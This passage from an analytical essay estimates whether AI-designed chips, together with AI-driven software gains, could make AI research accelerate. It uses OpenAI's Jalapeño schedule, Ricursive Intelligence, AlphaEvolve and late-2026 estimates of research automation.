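Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. The calculation makes three doubtful assumptions: that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, that AI can do all of the work, and that new chips are available immediately.

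Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that technology for dividing up research has usually kept pace with the number of researchers, but may not if AI multiplies that number very quickly. An r of 1.5 with perfectly divisible work falls to 0.9 if doubling the number of researchers raises their total output by only about half.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the case in which people still have to do some of the tasks:

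**maximum research capacity = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))**

L is the capacity of the human researchers alone, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity σ measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. If AI can do 80% of the tasks and σ is 0, unlimited computing power raises research capacity at most fivefold. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 25-fold. Once research is near this limit, better chips add almost nothing until AI can do more of the tasks.

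If AI becomes more capable but no cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in this model a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth. Better chips can help because they let a company run more automated researchers on the same budget.

### Thirty months for one turn of the loop

The third assumption, that new chips are available immediately, is the least realistic. OpenAI began work on Jalapeño in mid-2024, reached tape-out in November 2025 and planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026. The whole process would take about 30 months, 16 before tape-out and 14 after it. Going from the first RTL to tape-out took nine months, so halving that stage would save 4.5 months, or 15% of the total.

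Design could become much faster than that. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified an accelerator, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification written by two human architects. Redwood runs on an FPGA, so the two weeks don't include preparing a layout for a factory. The table shows how much shorter Jalapeño's schedule would be even if the layout work were equally fast.

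| Change to the schedule | Total time | Speed of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 1× |
| First RTL to tape-out takes half as long | 25.5 months | 1.18× |
| First RTL to tape-out takes two weeks | 21.5 months | 1.40× |
| All work before tape-out takes no time | 14 months | 2.14× |

If each generation still brought the same improvement, the 18% faster cycle in the second row would raise growth in performance per dollar once, from 49% a year to about 60%. For growth to keep accelerating, the company would have to keep shortening the cycle or make each generation a bigger improvement than the last, and the 14 months after tape-out limit how short the cycle can get.

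An experienced company may need less time after tape-out. Peddie says in *OpenAI's Jalapeño* that Nvidia's Rubin reached tape-out a month before Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues report that Rubin systems were starting to ship in late August 2026, about ten months after Rubin's tape-out.

Companies also develop several generations of chips at once. OpenAI said in August that its second chip was "deep in development" and its third was taking shape. Overlapping projects let a company release chips more often, but they don't shorten the feedback loop. The models helping with OpenAI's second chip still run almost entirely on other companies' hardware, because its first chip, Jalapeño, isn't yet available in large numbers.

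As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that deployment had begun. Axios reported in August that OpenAI expected to have a limited number of systems in place during the year. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips in SB Energy* describes negotiations over about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data center that OpenAI would lease. That is 3% of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and Broadcom have agreed to deploy, and enough for about 240,000 chips at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including the host computers. According to Peddie, OpenAI's near-term goal is only 100 megawatts.

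### Why some researchers and companies expect a strong loop

Even if better chips can't sustain acceleration alone, they may do so together with better software. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and three co-authors study this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They model an economy in which progress in one research sector makes the others more productive. Growth also funds more research, as in OpenAI's description of its business. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

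A simplified example with made-up numbers shows why combining the chip and software loops matters. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its chips' performance multiplied by its software's efficiency. Suppose the return to research is 0.5 for chips and 0.7 for software, meaning that doubling the total research effort in both fields doubles chip performance 0.5 times and software efficiency 0.7 times. Either loop would slow down by itself. If AI does all the research in both fields, however, each doubling of total effort doubles the number of AI researchers 1.2 times, so progress accelerates.

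In one of the paper's simulations, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. This result is a reason not to judge the chip loop in isolation, but it is little evidence about chip design itself, because most of the simulated automation is in software research. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the tasks that people still do fast enough.

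Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who worked on AlphaChip at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build this kind of loop. "The idea of a recursive self-improvement loop is what inspires us," Goldie said in The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026). Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that by January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation, with fewer than ten employees. He also mentions critics who say self-improving AI has so far worked only for narrow tasks.

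Ricursive Intelligence's founders argue that chip design has become the critical bottleneck for AI progress, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* estimates that a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months to design and that the cost is $600–650 million for a 3-nanometre process, 50–70% of it for human labour. If AI did half of that labour at almost no cost, the total would fall by 25–35%, and many more companies could afford a chip suited to their own models. Sequoia, which has invested in Ricursive, gives cost figures far above the $50–100 million that Etched gave for a custom chip project.

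*Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a 65-billion-parameter language model that Ricursive Intelligence trained from scratch for $32 million. The company says it built the model "to begin closing the loop", and a variant powers its chip-design platform. The engineers fitted the model's architecture to Nvidia's hardware, and the announcement doesn't report any chip that the platform has designed.

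OpenAI has working silicon, which makes its case stronger. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI for Chip Design* describes a team called AI for Chips that aims to improve chips and shorten design cycles. OpenAI's Sarah Friar argues that AI progress compounds fastest when the whole system improves together. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, she describes signals from products flowing back to improve the models and hardware. Neither she nor the company gives a figure for how much one cycle adds to the next, so their statements support the claim that a loop exists, but not that it is accelerating.

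### Factories, memory and small gains

A company's computing power depends on both the number and the quality of its chips. Better designs mainly improve each chip. To get many more chips, the industry needs more factory capacity, memory, electricity and data centers. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years.

A better circuit may help little if memory is in short supply. Jalapeño needs 216 GiB of HBM4 per chip, so 240,000 chips would need about 52 million GiB. Making the matrix unit 10% smaller doesn't reduce that amount. OpenAI also has to compete for HBM4 with Nvidia and AMD, which use it in their flagship GPUs. Peddie sees hardware supply and data center operations as the real constraints on Jalapeño, rather than the chip's design. This contradicts the Ricursive founders' argument, at least for a company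 that already has a good chip.

New chips also join a large stock of old ones, so a better design raises total computing power by less than it improves each chip. If a company has a million accelerators and adds 100,000 that are twice as fast, its total computing power rises by only 20%. Adding 100,000 ordinary chips would have raised it by 10%, so the better design adds the remaining 10 percentage points.

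AI's measured contribution to a single design is modest too. The smaller matrix unit could have raised Jalapeño's peak speed by at most about 11%. Spread over 30 months, that is roughly 4% a year, while chips already improve by 49% a year. The weeks AI took off the schedule add a little more.

This doesn't prove that the return to research, r, is below 1, because r depends on how gains change as research effort grows, and Jalapeño is only one generation. OpenAI's second chip will be a more useful test if the company reports what AI contributed to it. Even then, AI might contribute more because software advances improved the models, with little help from Jalapeño.

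### The faster route through software

Software improvements avoid most of these delays because they run on existing chips. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, the language model that powers AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues report in the AlphaEvolve white paper that the kernel became 23% faster on average, that Gemini's training time fell by 1%, and that work which had taken engineers months took days of automated experiments.

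Judging from the two percentages, the kernel probably accounted for only about 5% of training time. A 1% saving is about a day in a three-month training run. That is a small gain, but Google could run the faster kernel on all the chips training Gemini without manufacturing anything. AlphaEvolve's much smaller change to a TPU circuit could only be used in the next chip.

Kernel improvements will eventually run out because no kernel can exceed the roofline limit. Changes to the model and its training have more room for improvement. Ricursive reports that a series of changes let it match the coding performance of Olmo 3's open training recipe with up to 16 times less compute. Chips improving at 49% a year would take about seven years to provide the same saving. The 16-fold saving is a best case for models with 4 billion parameters, and part of it comes from training on more code. The company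 doesn't credit AI with finding the changes, so the comparison only shows how large software gains can be.

There is also some evidence that the software loop could accelerate by itself. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. By the formula above, each doubling would take 11% to 28% less time than the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. A chip that entered design when that period of acceleration began might only just have reached tape-out by its end.

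The estimates are uncertain because they are based on limited historical data. The largest training runs can take three months or more, which slows the software loop too, unless developers find ways to improve existing models without repeating those runs.

### Estimates from late 2026

According to Chan and colleagues (September 2026), AI hasn't yet made researchers productive enough to start an intelligence explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close. They report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people giving only general oversight. By August the figure was 26%.

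These shares don't directly measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% is treated as the share of tasks AI can do, the formula for maximum research capacity gives a limit of 1.35 times the human level when σ is 0 and 1.8 times when σ is 0.5. The true effect could be higher because AI also helps people with the other tasks, or lower because computing power is limited and researchers still have to check AI's work.

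Most of this evidence leaves out chip design. Chan and colleagues deliberately restrict their analysis to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a model with separate software, hardware and data sectors as future work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its original model around the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than its human software engineers. None of these sources estimates how much AI-designed chips speed up AI research.

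Leaving out hardware could make the forecasts too slow, because better chips would add to the gains from software, or too fast, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they must, since small experiments sometimes predict large-scale results well. If they must, millions of automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computing power, and the pace of AI progress would depend on how quickly companies could design, manufacture and install more chips.
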